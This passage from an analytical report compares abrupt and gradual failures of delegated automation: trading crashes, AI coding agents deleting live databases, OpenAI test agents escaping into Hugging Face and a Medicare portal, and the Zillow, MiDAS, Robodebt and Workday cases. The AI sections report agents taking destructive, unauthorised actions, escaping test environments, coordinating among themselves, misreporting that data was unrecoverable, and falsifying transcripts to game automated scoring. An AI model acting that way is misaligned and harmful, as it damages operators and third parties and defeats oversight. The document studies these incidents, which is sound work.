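The three market-wide events score high on baseline because the price a few minutes earlier serves as the baseline, though an imperfect one in 2010, when shares were already falling. They are weak on attribution, and when no operator has been identified, it makes little sense to ask how much of the loss the operator bore.

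Citi's loss was small for a bank its size, but the fall in Swedish shares was obvious to anyone watching them. CrowdStrike rates only medium on baseline because other airlines recovered sooner than Delta, which suggests that some of Delta's loss was avoidable. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% on the day, which hurt its owners, but the company kept nearly all its customers, who had paid for most of the damage.

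Knight is the only case that scores high on all six properties, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens when automation fails. It is still useful, because if competitors, markets and regulators didn't respond well to this failure, they are unlikely to respond better to one that is harder to read.

### Pauses, price bands and the audit trail

Regulators acted on the flash crash before they knew what had caused it. On June 10, 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10% within five minutes, according to official text that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces. Regulators can use a pause without knowing the cause, because it works the same way whether the trouble comes from a careless fund manager, a spoofer or a late data feed. It also gives people time to check whether a price is real.

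The SEC banned stub quotes that November. It later replaced the pauses with price bands, which stop a share from trading too far above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading halts for five minutes. The SEC also tightened the circuit breakers that halt the whole market, which were triggered four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. SIFMA judges that they worked, though its members include many of the firms whose systems were being tested. The price bands worked less well on August 24, 2015, when they caused more than 1,200 halts and made it harder for traders to price the funds that held the halted shares.

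The exchanges also had to set clearer rules for which trades they would cancel. Traders had told investigators that they were reluctant to buy on May 6 because they didn't know which purchases would stand. Clearer rules encourage buying in a crash and determine who bears the loss. They are part of the reason Knight could get so few of its trades canceled in 2012.

Regulators' ability to work out what had happened improved more slowly. Schapiro told Marketplace in 2011 that the SEC had proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single record of every order and trade, to help it reconstruct such events much more quickly. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and brokers began reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash. Opponents have objected to its cost and the risk of a data leak ever since. In February 2025 the SEC let firms stop reporting most individual customers' names, addresses and years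 of birth, and in July a federal appeals court threw out the plan for splitting the cost between exchanges and brokers. The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, so it would have left out the E-mini, where the flash crash began. The Chicago exchange already kept its own record of those trades.

### Knight's penalty and what rivals did

A rule meant to prevent failures like Knight's was already in force. The SEC adopted the market-access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, and it requires the chief executive to certify those controls every year. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its systems in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.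 The chief executive signed the certification in March 2012, five months before the failure.

Knight had also had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million at Monday's open. That loss was sudden, easy to date and entirely Knight's. Knight responded by changing that one system and adding an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out orders that made no sense. The SEC later criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

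The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the market-access rule, and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls, according to an SEC press release (2013). The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much deterrence. The order was more useful to rivals as a detailed diagnosis of the failure. Any broker could read it for free and then have a second technician check each installation, make its router compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, and set a limit at which trading would stop automatically.

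Investors and customers had responded long before. Knight's shares lost about three quarters of their value in two days. On Kothari and Warner's figures, that is a fall of about ten standard deviations for a share of average volatility. Several large brokers sent their orders elsewhere. Within a week, Knight had to sell most of itself to a group of investors for $400 million, and in July 2013 it merged with one of them, GETCO.

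The selection argument fits the events so far, since Knight was careless and lost its independence within a year. But its new owner, GETCO, was a high-frequency trading firm at least as dependent on automation. GETCO was presumably better at running automated trading systems, but no more likely to have people route the orders.

The official response had the same aim. The SEC wrote that automated trading had benefits and that controls had to "keep pace" with it. Every remedy in the order adds a safeguard around the router without reducing what the router may decide. After 2010, too, regulators added pauses, which hand decisions back to people for only five minutes at a time, and bands within which the programs could keep trading.

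Small investors may have come closest to actually withdrawing. In September 2010, Schapiro said that money had flowed out of US equity funds every week since the crash and that brokers had told the SEC their customers were pulling back, according to InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*. But Europe's debt crisis also gave them reason to sell, and they were avoiding the market rather than choosing between more and less automated firms.

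Adding safeguards was probably the right response to Knight's failure. Routing orders by computer was profitable and usually reliable, and a check that takes one technician a few minutes would have prevented the loss. A firm that delegates too much can also correct the problem by making its system more reliable, which was possible here because the fault was specific and easy to fix.

This evidence doesn't rule out that some firms delegated less. A broker that read the order and dropped its plan to automate another desk would have had no reason to announce it, so such decisions leave no public record to count.

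## AI agents that fail abruptly

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out in steps, usually without a person approving each one. Some agents have failed as suddenly as Knight's router and left records almost as clear. In many of the best-known cases, an agent deleted its operator's data.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin described the loss on social media, and Replit's chief executive soon confirmed it.

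Outsiders could tell which system had deleted the data and what the database would otherwise have contained, and the person who had chosen to run the agent bore the loss. Only the size of the loss was in doubt. The agent reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin then restored it by hand. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless refers to "permanent data loss", so anyone who learned of the failure from the monitor would overestimate the damage.

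Nine months later, on April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent was working in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

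Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all of it, according to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The lasting harm was therefore over a day of disruption and a lot of manual work, much of it by PocketOS' customers.

Responsibility for this failure is harder to assign. The agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. PocketOS had stored a credential that allowed far more than the agent's task required, and Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately and gave customers no way to undo it. Each of these was necessary for the harm to occur, and they involve several companies. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a credential could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower credentials existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

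Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a message listing the safety rules it had broken. The message is weak evidence of the cause because a language model writes it after the event, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the action. Replit's agent had been wrong about whether the data could be restored, which is much easier to check.

Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, where previously it delayed only those made on its website. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, one customer reported adding an extra backup after reading Crane's post. A firm that learned from another's failure in this way kept its agents and added some protection against them. Replit had promised better ways to undo an agent's mistakes in July 2025, but Railway extended its delay to all deletions only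 after the lack of one had affected a customer. Railway was thus slow to learn from Replit, even though the two companies have similar customers.

### A disputed cause at Amazon

In December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use to manage their costs. Four people told the Financial Times, in a report summarised by The Decoder, that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon called the event brief and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", according to The Standard.

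Both accounts could be true, since either narrower access or a better decision by the agent would have prevented the interruption. But a rival that accepts Amazon's account will check its own permissions, while one that accepts the account of the Financial Times' sources may also give its agents less to decide.

Amazon has a commercial interest in the first explanation because it sells Kiro. It had also set a goal for 80% of its staff to use the tool every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the staff meeting to discuss them. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI.

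Other users can be just as quick to blame a person. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who reported on Reddit that a coding agent had deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. The prevailing view in more than 1,400 replies was that the developer should have kept a copy elsewhere. That is sound advice, but it also lets everyone who has a backup conclude that the failure isn't relevant to them.

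Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has a reason to count generously. The total can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how many agents were running. It also probably includes few failures that took months to notice.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

Unlike the deletions, the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, harmed a firm that had no part in running the agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when agents got out of the test environment. The table draws on Hugging Face's disclosure and the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

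| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in a training run reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | An alert leads to a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI's on-call staff allow to continue | OpenAI's responders |
| July 5–7 | After a second alert, OpenAI shuts down an internal service that agents have taken over, then resumes its tests | OpenAI's responders |
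| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion itself |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but nobody can name the operator |
| July 19 | A third alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, which sees no connection yet |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
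| July 21 | OpenAI admits this publicly | Everyone |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Everyone, in much more detail |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the failure within days and could describe what the agents had done, but it didn't know whose they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it wrongly assumed that an attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely available model that had none. For five days, a company that acted on this account would have prepared for attacks by criminals and had no reason to check its own tests.

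OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later concerned activity that had played no part in the break-in, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the agents by itself, but it took only a day once the two companies compared their evidence.

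The earlier alerts resemble the 97 e-mails that nobody at Knight acted on. OpenAI had the information weeks before the break-in, but its incident responders didn't grasp how much the agents were communicating with one another. Its response on July 5 also resembles how Knight handled its test-data loss in 2011. OpenAI repaired the service the agents had taken over and restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner.

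### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, so they could pass anyway.

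The investigation was independent within limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report discloses every removal important to their conclusions. They looked mostly at July 7 to 13, and their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's handling of the alerts. The account of who at OpenAI missed what therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

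The records were also not entirely reliable, because about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified to mislead the scoring system. An investigator of Knight's failure could assume that the router hadn't altered its own logs. The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

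Both companies revised their accounts as they learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes several changes, including OpenAI's later statement that the agents had also used four accounts on other outside services. Dubach argues that dated corrections are a strength because they preserve what each company knew at the time. METR, where two of the three investigators work, wants outside researchers to be able to determine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

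### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, almost a month before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics through a data portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, during a review of its training incidents prompted by the break-in. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the agent's access, by e-mailing a publicly listed address. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

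The access was as abrupt as the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could eventually date it to the day, but it caused no loss that anyone would notice. By OpenAI's account, the agent took no personal health records and no service went down. Without some sign of damage, Australian officials had no reason to look for an operator, so they couldn't establish the cause. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

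Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts first, and that it should have given partial information sooner. But most of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI found the breach. It found the breach in August, so detection took 44 to 74 days and reporting took the remaining 10 to 40. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would still have left Australia uninformed for at least 47 days.

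Warnings can also stall after they reach a government. Emails and text messages from the affair show delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Many of these incidents were presumably minor, but a rival needs to know about those too to estimate how often agents exceed their instructions.

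### Scoring the cases

An asterisk marks a score that rests only on the operator's own account. As with the trading failures, the scores are judgments.

| Failure | Speed | Size | Localization in time | Attribution | Baseline | Loss borne by operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent, 2025 | High | Medium* | High | High | High | High* |
| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | Unknown |
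| PocketOS, 2026 | High* | Medium* | High | Medium | High | Medium* |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | High | Medium | High | High | High | Medium* |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | High* | Low* | High* | High* | High | Low |

In the first three cases, the operator is whoever ran the agent, so Lemkin and PocketOS count as operators, and Replit and Cursor as suppliers. The baseline is easy to establish in every case, because without the failure the database would still be there, or the agent would not have entered anyone else's systems. The Hugging Face case scores high on attribution only from July 20. The Medicare breach scores high because OpenAI came forward, but it would have scored low in July.

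OpenAI's share of the Hugging Face loss is medium because the loss reached it indirectly. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, while OpenAI's costs came from stopping work and searching for other incidents. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on that search, or over $180 million if it continued for a year. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

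### What other developers did

OpenAI's search is the clearest case of one prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. It uncovered the Medicare breach and now covers tests back to November 2025. Its competitors' disclosures are harder to interpret. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta made a disclosure on August 5 and Google in September.

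The timing suggests that OpenAI's case led the others to look for similar incidents or to publish ones they already knew about, but it doesn't show which, and a company may already have been investigating. If Anthropic was looking for the first time, OpenAI's failure revealed a problem that Anthropic had missed for at least three months. If Anthropic already knew, the failure only made it harder to stay silent. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

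The August reports gave developers more usable detail, much as the SEC's order on Knight did for brokers. OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model that kept trying for a very long time, and messages between agents, and any developer can check its own tests for these conditions.

Companies that only use agents also had an early account to learn from. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) appeared six days after OpenAI's admission. It was written for security chiefs whose companies run agents, and hundreds of them had reviewed it. A reader could use it to improve security without changing how many decisions their company hands to agents.

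### Customers, investors and governments

There is no good evidence that OpenAI lost customers, revenue or market value over the Hugging Face incident. Its shares weren't publicly traded in July, so nobody can run an event study on them. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. British investors seemed to care little about harm to third parties, so a weak reaction would not be surprising.

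The Kiro failure was far too small to show up in Amazon's share price. Even if the shares were as steady as the least volatile tenth of the US shares that Kothari and Warner examined, a fall on a known day would have to be about 3.5% for an observer to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $70 billion.

The Australian government reacted strongly to a breach that did little measurable harm. It set up a task force, began to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and is considering making it mandatory to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the episode "utterly unacceptable". Australians prize Medicare, and people needed no technical knowledge to understand that OpenAI had stayed silent for a long time.

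The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to a September 2026 Axios report, the inquiry began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't have been a response to that admission. The Australian inquiry and the Californian proposals for wider reporting are better evidence that the failures prompted governments to act.

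### Whether anyone delegated less

OpenAI reduced what it allowed its systems to do. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the break-in. It paused training of its latest models in August and again in September, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Giving up a launch for that reason was a correction of over-delegation, made at a real commercial cost.

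This is the strongest evidence from AI for the selection argument, but it comes from the operator with by far the best view of the failure. OpenAI had the transcripts and the failed tests, and could act without waiting for a competitor or an investor to read them. Its decision also partly limits other firms, because they can't hand work to a model they can't obtain. They can still give more work to the models they have, or buy a different one.

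The firms that deploy agents have mostly added safeguards. Replit separated test databases from live ones and began building a planning-only mode for its agent. Railway made deletions reversible. Crane asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation step that no agent could complete by itself, so that a person would at least have to make the decision to destroy data. Lemkin came closest to advising other firms to hold back. He told Fortune that software built this way was "not quite there today" for many commercial uses, though he expected it to get there.

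OpenAI's report also gives customers a reason to keep using its products as before. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to compromise systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI is the only source for that figure. Even if it is correct, it covers only break-ins during a cybersecurity test, so customers would have to measure separately how often an agent deletes the wrong database.

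## Delegated decisions that fail gradually

A program that sets prices, checks benefit claims or screens job applicants makes thousands of small decisions. Most of its mistakes are too small to notice individually, so losses can build up for months or years. Four cases differ in how long the losses built up and in who established what had gone wrong. Zillow, a US property website, priced houses partly with machine learning. The state of Michigan and the Australian government used fixed rules that people had written, so their failures involved automation but no AI. Workday, which makes software for personnel departments, is defending a lawsuit over screening tools that the plaintiffs describe as AI.

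### Zillow's houses

Zillow Offers bought, renovated and resold houses. From February 2021, the company used its machine-learned estimate of a home's value as its opening cash offer for some houses. Its profit depended on forecasting each house's resale price several months ahead.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it was writing $304 million off the value of its houses because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

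The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house bought in the quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was then offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion. That is about $400,000 each, so Zillow had overpaid by about 8%. Two competent valuers could differ by that much over a single house, but the error was unmistakable over thousands of houses.

Outsiders could see the failure partly because of accounting rules. Zillow reported its house-buying division separately from its profitable advertising business. The division lost $422 million before tax in the quarter, compared with about $118 million in the previous six months. Companies must also write down inventory as soon as they expect to sell it for less than it cost. Without that rule, the loss would have appeared gradually as the houses sold over the following months. The write-down relied on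 Zillow's own forecast of resale prices, which could be checked against each later sale.

The cause was harder to establish. Zillow first blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, then said house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected. Zillow also said the business would need too much capital to reach a profitable size, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, a housing economist said "COVID broke our models", which would mean every forecaster had the same problem.

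Zillow's shares were down 19% the next morning (RTTNews, 2021), though some of that fall must reflect the loss of a business that investors had expected to grow. Rivals reacted much less than investors. Opendoor, the largest, kept buying houses and lost more than $900 million in one quarter when the housing market weakened in 2022. Redfin closed its smaller house-buying business in November 2022, a year after Zillow did. Rising interest rates caused much of the damage that year, so Opendoor may not have repeated Zillow's mistake. But a rival that blamed Zillow's losses on haste or bad management had no reason to doubt its own pricing.

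### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud in benefit claims. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules supplied by the agency.

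1. The program compared what claimants and employers had reported, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no reply came within 10 days online or 14 by post, it recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant wrote that any error was accidental.
3. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
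4. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, it took the money from tax refunds, and the agency could then take it from wages.

Many of the discrepancies weren't real. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, the pay comes to $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have worked throughout and lied about it. This kind of averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

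The state's first review covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and overturned 93% of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes the final review, which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or about 44,000 in all.

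These percentages measure false findings of fraud, not whether claimants owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The mistake still harmed them because of the penalty. Someone who had received $1,000 in error owed $1,000, but the program could demand $5,000.

Michigan's legislature responded by requiring a person to verify every fraud finding. The 44% reversal rate suggests that this is only a partial remedy, because staff could use the same logic trees as the computer. A consultant had earlier proposed that examiners review the program's recommendations but need a manager's approval to disagree, which would give busy examiners good reason to agree.

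Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants.

Many victims couldn't see the failure even in their own cases. MiDAS posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and many learned of the accusation only after the deadline for appeals. The appeals that went ahead produced the first useful figures. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. In February 2016 the state's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld just 8% of the fraud findings they considered, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment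 agency's computer failed* (2016). The audit also found that judges had upheld only 21% of the agency's other decisions, so the agency did badly on appeal in general, but worse in fraud cases.

The agency had switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after the launch. It took a federal lawsuit to halt collections until staff had reviewed each case, and a request from Sander Levin, a member of Congress, to prompt the review that produced the 93% figure. On January 27, 2017, more than three years after the launch, Wanda Stokes, the official responsible, apologised in an interview with the Associated Press (2017).

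Two of the agency's supervisors escaped liability. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that no earlier case had clearly established that notices like those sent to the remaining plaintiffs were unlawful. This reasoning may protect officials who introduce a new kind of system, because few earlier cases address such systems.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in July 2015, also relied on averaging. It compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and could spread a year's income evenly across fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The lack of human oversight was new, according to Money Magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

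The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports. Money Magazine puts the number at 443,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* at more than 500,000, so the average was roughly A$3,500 to A$4,300 per person. An error rate like Michigan's would mean little here, because in 2020 the government zeroed every debt based on averaging, even for people who may have owed something.

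Anyone who understood the averaging rule could see its flaw without statistics. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that later examined it. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the scheme was known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law. The inquiry also criticised two watchdogs, the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

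The government could avoid a precedent by conceding individual complaints. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled it, and the case ended without a ruling on the scheme. A second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, produced a ruling that November. A few days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

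The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). That was 59 months after the scheme began and about 42 months after criticism became heavy, so for most of the delay outsiders had already found the failure and were waiting for a response. The debts also looked like money recovered for the taxpayer, so a reader of the budget could have mistaken the scheme for a success. The inquiry's own report, with 57 recommendations, came out in July 2023.

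### Workday and the rejected applicants

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He argues that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that use its software; he doesn't claim that it was his prospective employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claims together (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). The group includes people who have applied through Workday since September 2020, potentially millions, and they had until March 2026 to join, according to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026).

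That order doesn't establish that the software discriminates. Plaintiffs have to clear only a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, points out in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the court gave more weight to Mobley's account of the products than to Workday's evidence. The two sides disagreed about whether the software "recommends" applicants and whether all the applicants had faced a single policy.

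In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claims and also let newer claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) for the latter. As of late 2026, no court is known to have decided whether the software harms older applicants, and the federal age claims could end without an answer if a higher court accepts Workday's reading of the law.

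The plaintiffs who joined Mobley say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and failed almost every time. Such a record is weak evidence by itself, because even if every application had a 3% chance of leading to an interview, whoever sent it, about 5% of people who sent 100 applications would get no interviews.

Workday, or a court that obtained its data, could detect a small difference between age groups. If 3% of younger applicants and 2.7% of older ones pass the screening, an analyst needs about 38,000 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting it would not show the cause, because older people may apply for different jobs.

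### Whether automated decisions are easier to audit

One objection is that automated decisions should be more legible than human ones, because a program can log every decision and an auditor can rerun the program on old or invented cases. A manager who turns down an older applicant may keep no notes and may not know the real reason.

Michigan's records support the objection up to a point. In MiDAS, the word "batch" beside a stage of a case meant that the computer had carried it out. The agency's witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the judge noted that the log showed "batch" at the decisive stages, which had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state could also calculate separate error rates for the computer's findings and those that staff had handled. Few organisations could do that for two years of decisions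 by their own employees.

Repeatability could also help in the Workday case. An auditor could submit 10,000 applications twice, changing only the details that reveal age, and compare the results. Nobody could run such a test on human recruiters without their noticing. The test would miss some discrimination if the auditor overlooked a detail that stands in for age, such as the name of an obsolete programming language.

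But a complete log may not show whether a decision was right. MiDAS had no way to judge whether a claimant had intended to mislead the agency, so its records couldn't support its thousands of findings of intent. When claimants contested them, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations, according to Carr. Outsiders also need access to the log. The details of Mendyk's log emerged in a lawsuit years after the event.

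The objection is strongest for fixed rules. A judge can read a logic tree and see that it treats silence as fraud. Nobody can read the numbers inside a large machine-learning model that way, so an auditor has to infer its behaviour from tests and may choose the wrong ones. Even a readable rule helps only if someone has the power to act on it, as Robodebt's critics found.

Automation makes it easier for the people it harms to sue together. Because a single program handles so many applications, Mobley could argue that the applicants all faced the same policy. Applicants turned down by many prejudiced managers would probably have had to sue separately.

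### Scores and delays

The last column gives the time from the start of the failure to the operator's first clear public admission or apology. For Zillow, that time starts in July 2021, the beginning of the quarter in which the company bought the houses it wrote down. It starts at launch for the two government schemes, which were faulty from the beginning.

| Case | System | Speed | Size | Localization in time | Attribution | Baseline | Loss borne by operator | Time to acknowledgement |
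|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Machine learning, with staff | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | 4 months |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Fixed rules | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | Low | 39 months |
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | Low | 59 months |
| Workday (alleged) | AI, according to the plaintiffs | Unknown | Unknown | Low | Low | Low | Low | None |

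Both governments eventually repaid money, but they score low on loss borne by the operator because they stood to gain from the false debts until courts and critics intervened. They score only medium on baseline because a reviewer needed each person's weekly or fortnightly pay, which Michigan often struggled to get from employers. Workday's scores are based on the plaintiffs' allegations. If those are true, rejected applicants bear most of the loss.

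The government schemes' failures were easier to date and trace to a cause than Zillow's, yet acknowledging them took about ten to fifteen times as long. The most likely reason is that Zillow was losing its own money, though three cases can't prove that, and there were other differences. Zillow had to publish accounts every quarter, and it could close a business without admitting that it had broken the law. A government that admits to raising unlawful debts can expect to repay them.

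### Suppliers, staff and investments

Even a firm that bears the loss from its bad decisions can't respond if it doesn't detect the loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses to let AI make more of their decisions about hiring, investments and suppliers. A manager who examined any one of these decisions would usually find a reasonable justification for it, such as a lower price or faster delivery. If the AI's decisions are slightly worse than a good manager's, the only sign is that the firm does slightly worse each year than it could have.

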